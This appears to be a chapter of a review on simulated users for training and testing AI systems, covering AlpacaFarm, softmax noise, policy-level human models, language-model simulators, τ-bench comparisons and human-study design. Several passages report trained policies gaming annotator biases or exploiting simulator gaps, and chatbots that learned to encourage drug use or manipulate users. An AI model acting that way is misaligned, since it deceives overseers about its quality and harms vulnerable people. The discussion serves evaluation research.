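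The simulator ranked methods well. The four methods that learned from feedback finished in the same order with simulated labels as with human ones, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The paper's headline rank correlation of 0.98 also includes models that the experimenters didn't train, such as GPT-4, and for those it tests only the simulated judges. The settings carried over less well. The penalty for moving away from the starting model worked best at 0.02 with human labels but at 0.002 with simulated ones.

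### A better simulator that trained a worse chatbot

Dubois and colleagues then had people judge PPO chatbots trained on each kind of label.

| Labels used in training | Win rate with people |
|---|---|
| Human labels | 55% |
| One consistent GPT-4 annotator | 50% |
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| 13 annotators with 25% flips | 43% |

The simulator that behaved most like people produced a chatbot no better than the starting chatbot. Win rates in these experiments have standard errors of about 1.7 points, so the seven-point gap between the two simulators is unlikely to be due to chance.

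This is because a coin toss carries no information about what people want. If an annotator would pick the better answer 70% of the time, flipping 25% of the labels at random lowers this to 60%, which halves the lead over chance. A learner then needs about four times as many labels to reach the same confidence. On close pairs, the 10,000 labels in this experiment gave about as much information as 2,500 labels without flips.

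A researcher studying a training method will discard the trained chatbot, but the ranking of methods and the point at which further training does harm must still hold when people provide the labels. The simulated labels should therefore be as unreliable as human ones. A developer who plans to release the chatbot needs labels that match what most people prefer, and adding realistic mistakes only hides those preferences.

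Training on the consistent annotator is still risky. In the experiment where the win rate kept rising, GPT-4 both supplied the training labels and judged the results. Any preference that GPT-4 has and people don't would be trained into the model and then raise its score. Dubois and colleagues found two such preferences, for whichever answer came first and for answers written by the same model as the annotator. They controlled for both but warn that there may be others. Someone who trains a product on a consistent annotator should therefore use human judgments to decide when to stop training.

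Cleaning up labels also assumes that the variation in them is error. If a quarter of people really want shorter answers, a consistent annotator that follows the majority leaves out their preference.

### What softmax noise can test

AlpacaFarm's flips hit easy and hard pairs equally often. Researchers more commonly add noise by drawing labels from the softmax rule, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) do in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They ask how much a policy can improve as the number of comparisons grows, and prove this upper limit:

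$$\text{gain in true reward} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

M is the number of comparisons, and σ measures how much true reward varies between responses. K limits how far the policy may move from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. The proof treats rewards as independent draws from a bell curve, so training amounts to picking the best of many draws. The best draw improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If p is 1 and K is large, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only 38%.

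In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters replaced the user. It labeled up to 300,000 pairs of responses, and smaller reward models learned from the labels. The experimenters then let each small model choose among as many as 8,192 responses to new prompts and scored its choices with the large model. For the smallest model, a curve of the predicted shape explained 99% of the variation in the best reward reached. When they drew the labels from the softmax rule instead, 33.6% of the labels changed, and the curve still explained 95%. Aouad and colleagues describe the result as robust to preference noise.

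A test with a third of the labels wrong is less severe than it sounds, because softmax errors fall mostly on close pairs, where they do little harm. The small reward models also assume exactly this noise, so the errors average out with enough labels. The test shows that the method tolerates a lot of softmax noise, but not whether it tolerates other kinds.

A systematic error can do more harm than softmax noise that makes the same share of labels wrong. Suppose the quality and length of answers are independent and normally distributed, and annotators always pick the answer with the higher weighted sum of the two. If the weights make 33.6% of the labels wrong, selecting answers with a reward model trained on unlimited labels captures only 49% of the possible gain in quality. With softmax noise, it would capture all of the gain.

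A close fit to the predicted curve is no evidence against such a bias, because in this example the gain in quality still follows the predicted shape, at about half the height. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. Until those tests are done, a developer could keep the error rate at 33.6% and change which labels are wrong, for instance by flipping labels only in favor of the longer answer.

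### Different people, different settings, different days

Noise makes simulated users less reliable without making them differ from one another. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue that models of human feedback need to be personal, contextual and dynamic. An expert may be able to demonstrate a task almost perfectly, while a novice can only judge whether someone else did it well. A doctor will probably check information from an AI system more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. People also learn about the system as they use it, and their energy and motivation change.

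This is a position paper without experiments, but evidence from other studies supports parts of it. The people who compared tilted bars differed widely in β, and some of the people who chose between kidney patients became harder to predict over time. Lindner and El-Assady also consider B-Pref's simulated teachers a promising step, but criticize B-Pref because it isn't based on human data or on research on cognitive biases.

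They accept that more realistic models will make learning harder, and say this is the main reason researchers use simple ones. More realistic models also need more data. Suppose a developer wants a separate β for each of 100 people in each of three settings and four weeks, or 1,200 values in all. Collecting 100 answers per value would give only rough estimates, but would still take 120,000 answers and cost $36,000 at AlpacaFarm's prices. A statistical model that shares information between people would need fewer answers, but only if people resemble each other in the way the model assumes.

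A mixture of user types is an easier compromise. The designer writes a handful of types and assigns each simulated user one type for the whole session. Users then have different preferences from each other, but each user's preferences stay consistent, which fresh noise on each choice can't achieve. But a mixture of softmax users still can't produce a decoy effect.

Training on a mixture can also make the policy worse for smaller groups. Suppose a habit of the policy, such as leaving out explanations, raises the score by one point for 90% of users and lowers it by five points for the other 10%. The average score rises by 0.4 points, so training reinforces the habit. Adding the minority to the simulation doesn't protect them unless the policy can tell the groups apart or the developer scores each group separately.

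### Drawing a habit once: the Boltzmann policy distribution

A developer can record people and fit a model to what they did instead of writing user types by hand. The simplest such method, behavior cloning, trains a neural network to predict a person's next action in each situation. It can pick up habits that no designer would think to include, but it needs a lot of recordings from the same task.

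Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, tried to get similar accuracy with far less human data. Their model is a halfway case, because it starts from a known reward function and learns about a person only while watching them. It keeps the softmax rule but applies it to whole policies:

$$P(\pi) \propto \exp(\beta J(\pi))$$

Here π is a policy, a complete rule for what the person does in every situation, and J(π) is the average total reward it earns, with later rewards counting for less. A simulated person draws a policy once and keeps it. Good policies are still more likely than bad ones, but someone who has drawn a slightly bad policy tends to repeat the same mistake.

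In the paper's example, a person walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is better. Suppose A is worth one point less than B and β is 1. An ordinary softmax user takes A with probability 27% on the fifth day, just as on the first. Suppose instead that A is the usual route of 27% of people, and that everyone takes their usual route nine days out of ten. The probability that this person takes A is then 32% before we have seen them walk, 71% after one day on A, and 90% after four.

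There are far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximated the distribution with a neural network that receives a random vector along with the situation. Each vector produces a different policy. Training favors policies that earn a high reward, while a second network helps keep them varied. To predict a real person's actions, they generated thousands of games with these policies and trained a third network to guess the next action from everything the player had done so far.

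They tested the predictions on recordings of Overcooked, a game in which two players share a kitchen and cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, the ordinary softmax model predicted people's moves no better than random guessing. People often repeated the same poor move in the same spot, and the model kept predicting a better one. The policy version predicted moves almost as well as behavior cloning, although the cloned model had learned from a separate set of human games and the policy version used only the current game, which lasted less than three minutes.

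The result depends on knowing what the players want. In Overcooked the goal is obvious, but a developer trying to learn someone's preferences doesn't know the goal in advance. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve such learning too, but they didn't test it. The model also assumes that people are close to optimal most of the time. Like an ordinary softmax user, it can't produce framing effects, because it assigns value only to outcomes.

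They also used each model to train a robot partner for the game, then tested the partners with a behavior-cloned stand-in for a human player. Partners trained with the policy version did consistently better across the three kitchens than those trained with the ordinary softmax model. Oddly, partners that could remember the player's earlier moves did about as well as partners that couldn't. The benefit may therefore have come from practicing with varied players rather than from adapting to each one, although Laidlaw and Dragan point out that partners with memory may be harder to train.

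### When a policy leaves the recorded data

A fitted model's quality depends on its data, and a policy trained against the model can lead it into situations the data doesn't cover. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) explain the problem in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, also using Overcooked. A partner trained against a model of a person has an incentive to steer the game into situations that never came up between two people. The model's predictions there are mostly guesses, and the partner can learn to exploit them.

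Researchers usually start training from a random network, which still acts almost at random wherever the human recordings give it no guidance. Yang and colleagues' remedy was to start with a network that had already learned to play nearly perfectly by playing with itself, and then train it further on human games. Because this network could already make soup, the human data could be used to teach it how people fall short. This approach assumes that people play more like an expert than like a random player.

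They report that these models needed much less human data and worked in kitchens they hadn't seen. In a simulated user study, partners trained with ordinary cloned models did worse than partners that had only ever played with themselves. Partners trained with the improved models could do better than those in any other condition. Since the users were simulated, the study doesn't show that people would notice the difference.

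The same problem would affect a shopping assistant. If nobody in the recordings received the same offer ten times, the tenth answer from a shopper model fitted to those recordings is a guess. If that answer happens to be yes, the policy could learn to keep repeating offers. A shopper model that started from near-perfect choices would at least refuse a bad offer by default.

### Language-model users: too rational, and too easily moved

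Language-model users can react to wording, but their mistakes are harder to describe than a softmax user's, because no formula sets them.

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2024) compared several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with a large collection of people's choices between gambles. When the models simulated or predicted these choices, they stayed closer to expected value than people did. People also overestimate how rational others are, and what the models inferred from someone else's decisions correlated highly with what people inferred. A developer who reads the simulated answers may therefore find them convincing because they match how we expect people to choose more closely than how people actually choose.

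The models in that study are now two years old, but newer ones are also inaccurate about people. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) gave three models short profiles of survey respondents, including age, education and political party, and had them answer questions from three American surveys. The simulated respondents followed the party line far too closely. Their answers on unrelated topics, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. The highest figure came from GPT-6.1-Sol, the only closed frontier model in the test.

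A common response is to raise the model's temperature, a setting that controls randomness, to make the answers more varied. This weakens the correlations, but only because random answers don't correlate with anything. Bang and colleagues asked each simulated person the same questions twice and compared their consistency with that of real people who had answered ten days apart. Personas run on the open model Qwen had 52% of the human level of reliability, and a higher temperature reduced this to 34%. When asked again, real people moved to the other side of the scale on 8% of questions. Qwen personas with the usual remedies, which also include life stories and instructions to be diverse, did so on 15% to 18%.

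Their own method gives each persona lasting differences in its interest in politics, its values, and the issues on which it disagrees with its own party. A further step sharpens the answers so that each persona gives the same answer more often. On the same survey, these Qwen personas reached 95% of human reliability, and the correlations between their answers on unrelated topics were only 10% too strong. In softmax terms, the method replaces similar utilities and a low β with more varied utilities and a high β. It is also close to what Laidlaw and Dragan did in Overcooked.

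Bang and colleagues also tested framing, in a looser sense than in the disease problem. Respondents read a news-style message about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus, then rated federal spending. A message shifted people's ratings on its own topic by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. The shift was 0.64 for ordinary Qwen personas and 0.45 for personas run on Gemma, another open model. The personas with lasting differences reacted less, but their ratings still shifted by 0.31 to 0.48.

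Suppose half of all respondents support a proposal and opinions follow a bell curve. A shift of 0.10 standard deviations raises support to 54%, and a shift of 0.64 raises it to 74%. If a policy learns to word its messages for Qwen personas, its simulated gain would be six times its gain with real people. With a softmax user whose utilities are attached to outcomes, the simulated gain would be zero, which is too low.

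The messages that moved people most also tended to move the Qwen personas most (a correlation of 0.85). The personas might be useful for choosing which wording to test with people, but not for estimating how large its effect will be.

A single adjustment is unlikely to fix a simulated user that is too rational about gambles and too responsive to messages. More randomness would move its choices between gambles toward 50-50, but people depart from expected value in particular directions. The developer has to measure each kind of behavior that the policy could exploit. The repeat-question test works for language models as well as for people.

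### Users who leave things out

Simulated customers usually cooperate fully and state every detail that an agent needs. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when some of those details are missing. Their agents handled retail customer service or booked restaurants, hotels and trains, and a language model acted as the customer.

The experimenters hid parts of the customer's replies from the agent instead of prompting the customer to be vaguer, because a new prompt might also have changed the customer's goal. They replaced each sentence with the marker "inaudible" with a probability of 20% or 40%, without telling the customer which sentences were missing. The table shows how often the larger of their two agents completed the task.

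| Trained with | Retail, full replies | Retail, 40% masked | Bookings, full replies | Bookings, 40% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 47% | 32% | 77% | 69% |
| Full replies | 54% | 41% | 86% | 75% |
| 40% masked replies | 47% | 39% | 86% | 75% |

Masking hurt every agent, and training with masked replies didn't help. The experimenters also tried mixing different amounts of masking and increasing the amount gradually. When replies were masked, these methods raised the larger agent's score by at most about three points, while repeated runs of one setup differed by up to six.

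The agents had trouble working out which missing detail mattered, and Bao and colleagues found little evidence that the problem was asking too few questions. A prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made the booking agents ask questions about five times as often after a masked reply, but success hardly changed. The researchers then revisited 150 points in booking conversations where a needed detail seemed to have been lost. Restoring the customer's full reply raised success by 11 percentage points. A single request to repeat recovered 41% of that gain (25% in the 105 cases that passed a closer check), while asking after every masked reply recovered only 12%.

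The training method made this hard to learn. GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm the experimenters used, gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, so a turn that asks for the missing date gets no more than one that repeats a failed search. In their own method, the agent writes down what the task needs, what is missing and what it has tried. The algorithm then compares turns from different conversations that had reached the same point.

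With this method, the smaller agent completed 77% of bookings with 40% masking, compared with 72% for GRPO. When trained only on full replies, it still completed 73% with masked ones. On the booking tasks, better credit assignment therefore helped more than a more realistic customer. The evidence from retail is weaker, since the larger agent beat the best alternative by only one point.

Bao and colleagues included no human users in these experiments, and their masking is easier for an agent to notice than a real omission. An agent can learn to react to the word "inaudible", but a person who forgets to mention a date leaves no such marker.

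## Testing the trained model with real people

Even the most realistic simulated user is still a program, so the developer eventually has to test the trained model with people. A cheaper first check is to test it with kinds of simulated user that were not used in training. A model that fails with those probably isn't ready for a human study.

### Held-out simulated players, then sixteen people

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) did both with an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft. The player can see a blueprint of the house, but the assistant has to work it out from what the player does.

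They made eight simulated players. Two learned to build through reinforcement learning, and one of these was also rewarded for randomness, which makes it roughly a softmax user. Three imitated recordings of five people, and three combined this imitation with planning.

The softmax-like player was a poor model of people. After five minutes it had finished 96% of a house on average, while people had finished 42% and the best of the planning imitators 44%. Its error score for predicting people's moves was 12.2, compared with 2.0 for that imitator. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, guessing at random among the game's more than 20,000 actions would do better, scoring about 10.

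The experimenters trained one assistant with each of the eight simulated players and tested it with the other seven. The assistants trained with the two reinforcement learners did worst, and those trained with the planning imitators did best overall. This comparison is a little unfair because the six imitators all learned from the same recordings, so an assistant trained with one of them was tested with five similar players.

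Sixteen people then tried the assistant trained with the best planning imitator. Each person built the same house five times, once for practice and then in four conditions: alone, with this assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. The order varied between people, and they didn't know which helper they had. They rated this assistant's helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained one and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer building moves with this assistant than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided). In simulation, it had saved 27% of the moves.

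So an assistant trained entirely with a simulated player can help real people. But people tried only one of the eight assistants, so the study doesn't show that an assistant trained with the softmax-like player would have helped them less.

### The same agent with 451 people and 31 simulators

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared language-model users directly with people. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests for an airline and a shop while a language model plays the customer. In their study, 451 crowdworkers in the United States played the customer instead, and three people attempted each of the 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, served both these people and 31 different simulated customers.

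An automatic check compares the final state of the company's database with the expected one. The agent passed this check 63.6% of the time with real people. It did better with most general-purpose language models playing the user, passing up to 77.8% of the time. It did worse with four models fine-tuned to behave like users or people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following complicated role-play instructions.

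The simulated customers were easier to serve. The table compares people's messages with those of GPT-4o, one of the simulators.

| Share of messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Have three words or fewer | 29% | 1% |
| Contain polite wording | 15% | 49% |
| Express uncertainty | 7% | 15% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8% | 19% |

In one task, the agent asked a customer for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, an order number. The human customer typed only the name and ZIP code, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the customer, answered in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. When the agent made mistakes, people were more likely to complain or bluntly repeat themselves, while simulators tended to apologize and propose something else.

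Telling the simulator to be more difficult had mixed results in a trial on 50 tasks. The experimenters prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But its share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the agent's success rates moved further from its success rates with people.

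Zhou and colleagues also combined behavior, success rates and ratings into a score from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. Outside the GPT family, more capable models were not reliably better simulators.

After each conversation, people filled in a survey about the agent, and GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than people did, by an average of 1.11 points on a three-point scale. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, by 0.83 points out of five, but was slightly less likely to rate the task as completed.

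The automatic check could not replace asking people either. People judged the agent successful in 71% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. The 14-point gap in success rates is therefore a difference in how often the database ended up as expected, not in how often customers got what they wanted.

Participants were playing a role, so nobody stood to lose a real refund. The experimenters also used a language model to discard conversations in which the participant made too little effort. This may have removed some of the most impatient customers, in which case the real gap would be larger. More importantly, people talked to only one agent, so the study shows that simulators overstate how well this agent does, but not whether they would rank several agents incorrectly.

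### Fidelity depends on the task

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) covers coding and writing instead of customer service. The researchers took 5,000 real conversations of each kind and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. A language model described how each user behaved, such as how they made requests and reacted to answers. A program sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters, and the researchers compared how often real and simulated users fell into each one.

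The experimenters' measure of the gap is zero when the two distributions are identical. Between two sets of real users with similar goals, it was about 0.03 for coding and 0.02 for writing. For the closest simulators, it was 0.25 for coding and 0.41 for writing, and the closest one for writing had trained on overlapping data. A combination of two simulators with different habits was closer to real users than either alone, which supports training on a mixture. When the experimenters compared the raw conversations instead of the descriptions, all the simulators looked close to real users, but only because the texts shared topics and vocabulary.

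Some of the gap may come from differences between the assistants, since people react to what an assistant does. The simulated users talked to a recent Qwen model, while the real users had talked to other assistants.

Several simulators appear in both studies, including HumanLM-opinion, a small model trained to imitate people. It was among the three closest to real users on coding but scored only 46.9 out of 100 as a τ-bench customer. A developer therefore can't assume that a simulator validated on one task will be realistic on another.

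Simulators can be wrong even about a single click. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *What Would GPT Click*, had GPT models repeat 12 studies in which 3,431 people chose where to click first on an image of a website, app or diagram. The distribution of clicks differed significantly from people's in 53% of tasks. (All three researchers are affiliated with a company that runs a platform for user research, so they have a commercial interest in this result.)

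### Why matching past replies is not enough

A simulator that predicts recorded replies well can still fail with a new policy, because its average error depends on how often each situation comes up. Suppose it matches people exactly except after a repeated offer, when it accepts 60% of the time and people accept 10% of the time. If only 1% of the recorded replies follow a repeated offer, the average error is half a percentage point. If a new policy repeats offers so often that half of all replies follow one, the average error rises to 25 points, even though the simulator and the people are the same.

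*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) presents a simulator that deals with this problem for coding agents. If a recorded user complained that an agent had saved a change to the project too early, the complaint makes no sense if a new agent waits. The simulator therefore extracts what the user wanted, what they would accept as done, and what prompted each request. It checks the new agent's actions against these before replying.

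The researchers compared the simulator with several others on 89 recorded sessions. One, SWE-Together, follows a script of the user's recorded messages, with conditions for sending each. At reproducing single replies, the two scored 53 and 51 out of 100 for similarity to what the user had written. They were also about equal on sessions with the wording changed.

The more important test compared replays with an agent that repeated the actions the real user had objected to and replays with an agent that avoided them. A good simulator should give the second agent higher scores, because the user would have less to correct. Kim and colleagues scored each replay by the share of the user's goals that the agent met, with a penalty if it needed more messages than the real session. With their simulator, the second agent won 66% of the time, counting ties as half a win. With the scripted simulator,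 it won 56% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance. The scripted simulator often had no suitable message, and in 96% of the replays checked, it at some point just accepted the work or told the agent to continue.

With only 89 sessions, the difference between 66% and 56% could be partly luck. None of the real users worked with the changed agents, so the test can't show that they would have written these replies. It only shows that the simulator's reactions lead to the right comparison. In a separate study, 14 of 16 people changed how they ranked three agents after reading replays of their own sessions with them, which shows that the replays were convincing but not that they were accurate.

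### Deciding when to run a live experiment

Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, compared a simulation with what happened after a launch. YouTube Music asks new users to pick artists they like, and the researchers wanted to test new policies for choosing which artists to show. A live experiment is risky here because people go through this process only once, so if a bad policy puts them off, the researchers can't try a better one on them later.

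They fitted simulated users to logs of earlier sessions. The softmax formula for two options still gives the probability that a simulated user picks an artist, but a neural network computes the formula's input from the user's tastes and everything the user has seen and done in the session. The table shows how a new policy changed the numbers of artists that users selected and saw, with 95% confidence intervals.

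| | Users | Artists selected | Artists shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live experiment | 134,000 | −0.76% (−5.05 to +3.04) | −1.25% (−3.57 to +1.07) |
| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% (−0.11 to +2.83) | −1.02% (−1.74 to −0.31) |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% (−0.03 to +2.36) | −0.78% (−1.15 to −0.41) |

The simulation's results were closer to those of the launch than the live experiment's were. But its narrow intervals cover only the random variation between simulated users, not errors in the simulator itself, which adding more simulated users would not reduce.

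The evidence that the simulation can rank policies is weaker. It put three settings of another policy in the same order as a large live experiment when they were ranked by artists selected, but not when they were ranked by artists shown. A random guess would get the order of three settings right one time in six, and the top two settings in the live experiment differed by only 0.04 percentage points.

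Hsu and colleagues attribute their success to varied training data and to a new policy that wasn't radically different from the old ones. From this they suggest ways to decide when simulation is enough. One is to measure how far the new policy is from the policies in the training data, using the simulator's internal representation of the user. A policy that repeats offers ten times, when no earlier policy repeated any, would need a live test. Another is to find pairs of histories that the simulator represents the same way and check whether people behaved similarly after both. If they didn't, the representation leaves out something that affects behavior.

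They also recommend sometimes running live tests of policies that look poor in simulation. A live test will reveal that the simulator overrated a policy, but a developer who drops an underrated policy without testing it never discovers the mistake. These suggestions are sensible, but the researchers haven't tested them and don't give a cutoff for how different a policy has to be.

### A human test in steps

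1. Write down the claim before collecting data, such as "this assistant helps adults find a product they still want a week later". Freeze the model, choose the main outcome, and record the size of the effect that the simulation predicts.

2. Test the model on held-out users that differ in kind from the training users. If it trained with softmax users, hold out a satisficer, a user whose errors persist, a model fitted to recordings, and a language-model user. If the developer changes the model in response to these tests, they no longer count as held out, and the next round needs new ones.

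3. Run a pilot with 10 to 20 people. This is enough to find confusing instructions or alarming behavior, but not to estimate how well the model works.

4. Randomly assign people to the new model or the existing one, with the same tasks. If the budget allows, add a third group that uses a model trained only with ordinary softmax users. Without it, the study can't show whether the better simulated user made a difference.

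5. Compare the effects with the predictions. If the simulation predicted a gain of ten points and people show a gain of four, with an interval from one to seven, the direction carried over but the size did not. If there are several models, compare their order too.

6. Look for harms that the simulated user couldn't show. Ask people what they think the model did, such as whether it booked the flight, and compare their answers with the logs. Ask a week later whether they regret their choice. Count the people who quit, and look separately at groups who may be easier to mislead.

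7. Limit the conclusion to the people, tasks, model version and length of use in the study. A result from Americans playing airline customers for one conversation doesn't cover people who rely on an assistant for months.

### How many people the test needs

Suppose the existing model succeeds with 70% of users, and the developer wants to know if a new one lowers this to 60%. With separate groups and one task per person, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

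$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The result is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24)/0.01, or 353 people per group and 706 in all. At the $20 per person that Laidlaw and colleagues paid, this would cost about $14,000.

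The number depends heavily on the size of the fall. A fall to 50% needs only about 90 people per group, while a fall to 65% needs nearly 1,400. With 16 people per group, a test would detect the fall to 60% less than one time in ten. (The Minecraft study could use so few partly because each person tried every condition, and because counts of moves carry more information than a yes or no.)

Giving each person several tasks reduces the number of people needed. If everyone does five tasks, and the correlation between one person's results is 0.1, the developer needs 40% more conversations than with one task each, but only about 99 people per group. Everyone could also try both models in random order. If 20% of people succeed only with the old model and 10% only with the new one, about 230 people in total are enough. This works less well when people learn from their first attempt.

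Finding no significant fall doesn't show that the models are equally good. If both groups of 353 succeed 70% of the time, the margin of error on the difference is still about seven percentage points.

Rare harms are even harder to rule out. If the model manipulates 2% of users, that is only about seven people in a group of 353, too few to affect the average much. Even if the developer checks every conversation and finds no harm, the true rate could be as high as 0.8%.

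### Using simulation for broad comparisons

Testing fifty versions of a model on 353 people each would take more than 17,000 people, so developers need simulation to narrow the choice. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard ones. The developer should report whether the agents rank the same with people as with simulators.

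A simulator that overstates every version's success by 14 points still ranks the versions correctly. The ranking can be wrong if some versions gain more than others from an unusually polite and patient user. For example, an agent that never asks for missing details would look much better with customers who volunteer everything. AlpacaFarm's simulated labels put four training methods in the same order as human labels, but that is one case. The human test should therefore include a version that did badly in simulation as well as the two or three best.

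### Exposing people to a policy that may manipulate them

Simulation also lets a developer study harmful behavior without hurting anyone. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated feedback, and the chatbots learned to encourage drug use. Testing them on people with addictions to see whether the encouragement works would be wrong. If the developer finds manipulation when checking whether the policy exploits the simulator, they should fix the policy before any human study.

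A policy that passes those checks may still manipulate people in ways the simulated user can't react to. Role-play with imaginary money limits the damage, but people may be harder or easier to sway when they have no real money at stake. A compromise is to give participants $10 to spend, let them keep what is left, and repay whatever the policy manipulated them into giving up.

Warning participants about a specific trick would spoil the test. The developer can still tell them beforehand that some versions of the model may give misleading advice and that they can leave without losing their pay, then explain everything afterwards. An independent ethics board should approve this plan, and someone outside the development team should have the power to stop the study.

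Testing is hardest to justify on the people a manipulative policy would harm most. Recruiting more of them would give a better estimate of the harm but also expose more of them to it. For conversations about addiction or medication, it is safer to show transcripts to clinicians and ask what effect the replies would probably have.

Live experiments need more caution than paid studies, because users may not know they are taking part. The developer can start with a small share of users, leave out high-stakes requests, and decide in advance which complaints or losses will end the experiment.
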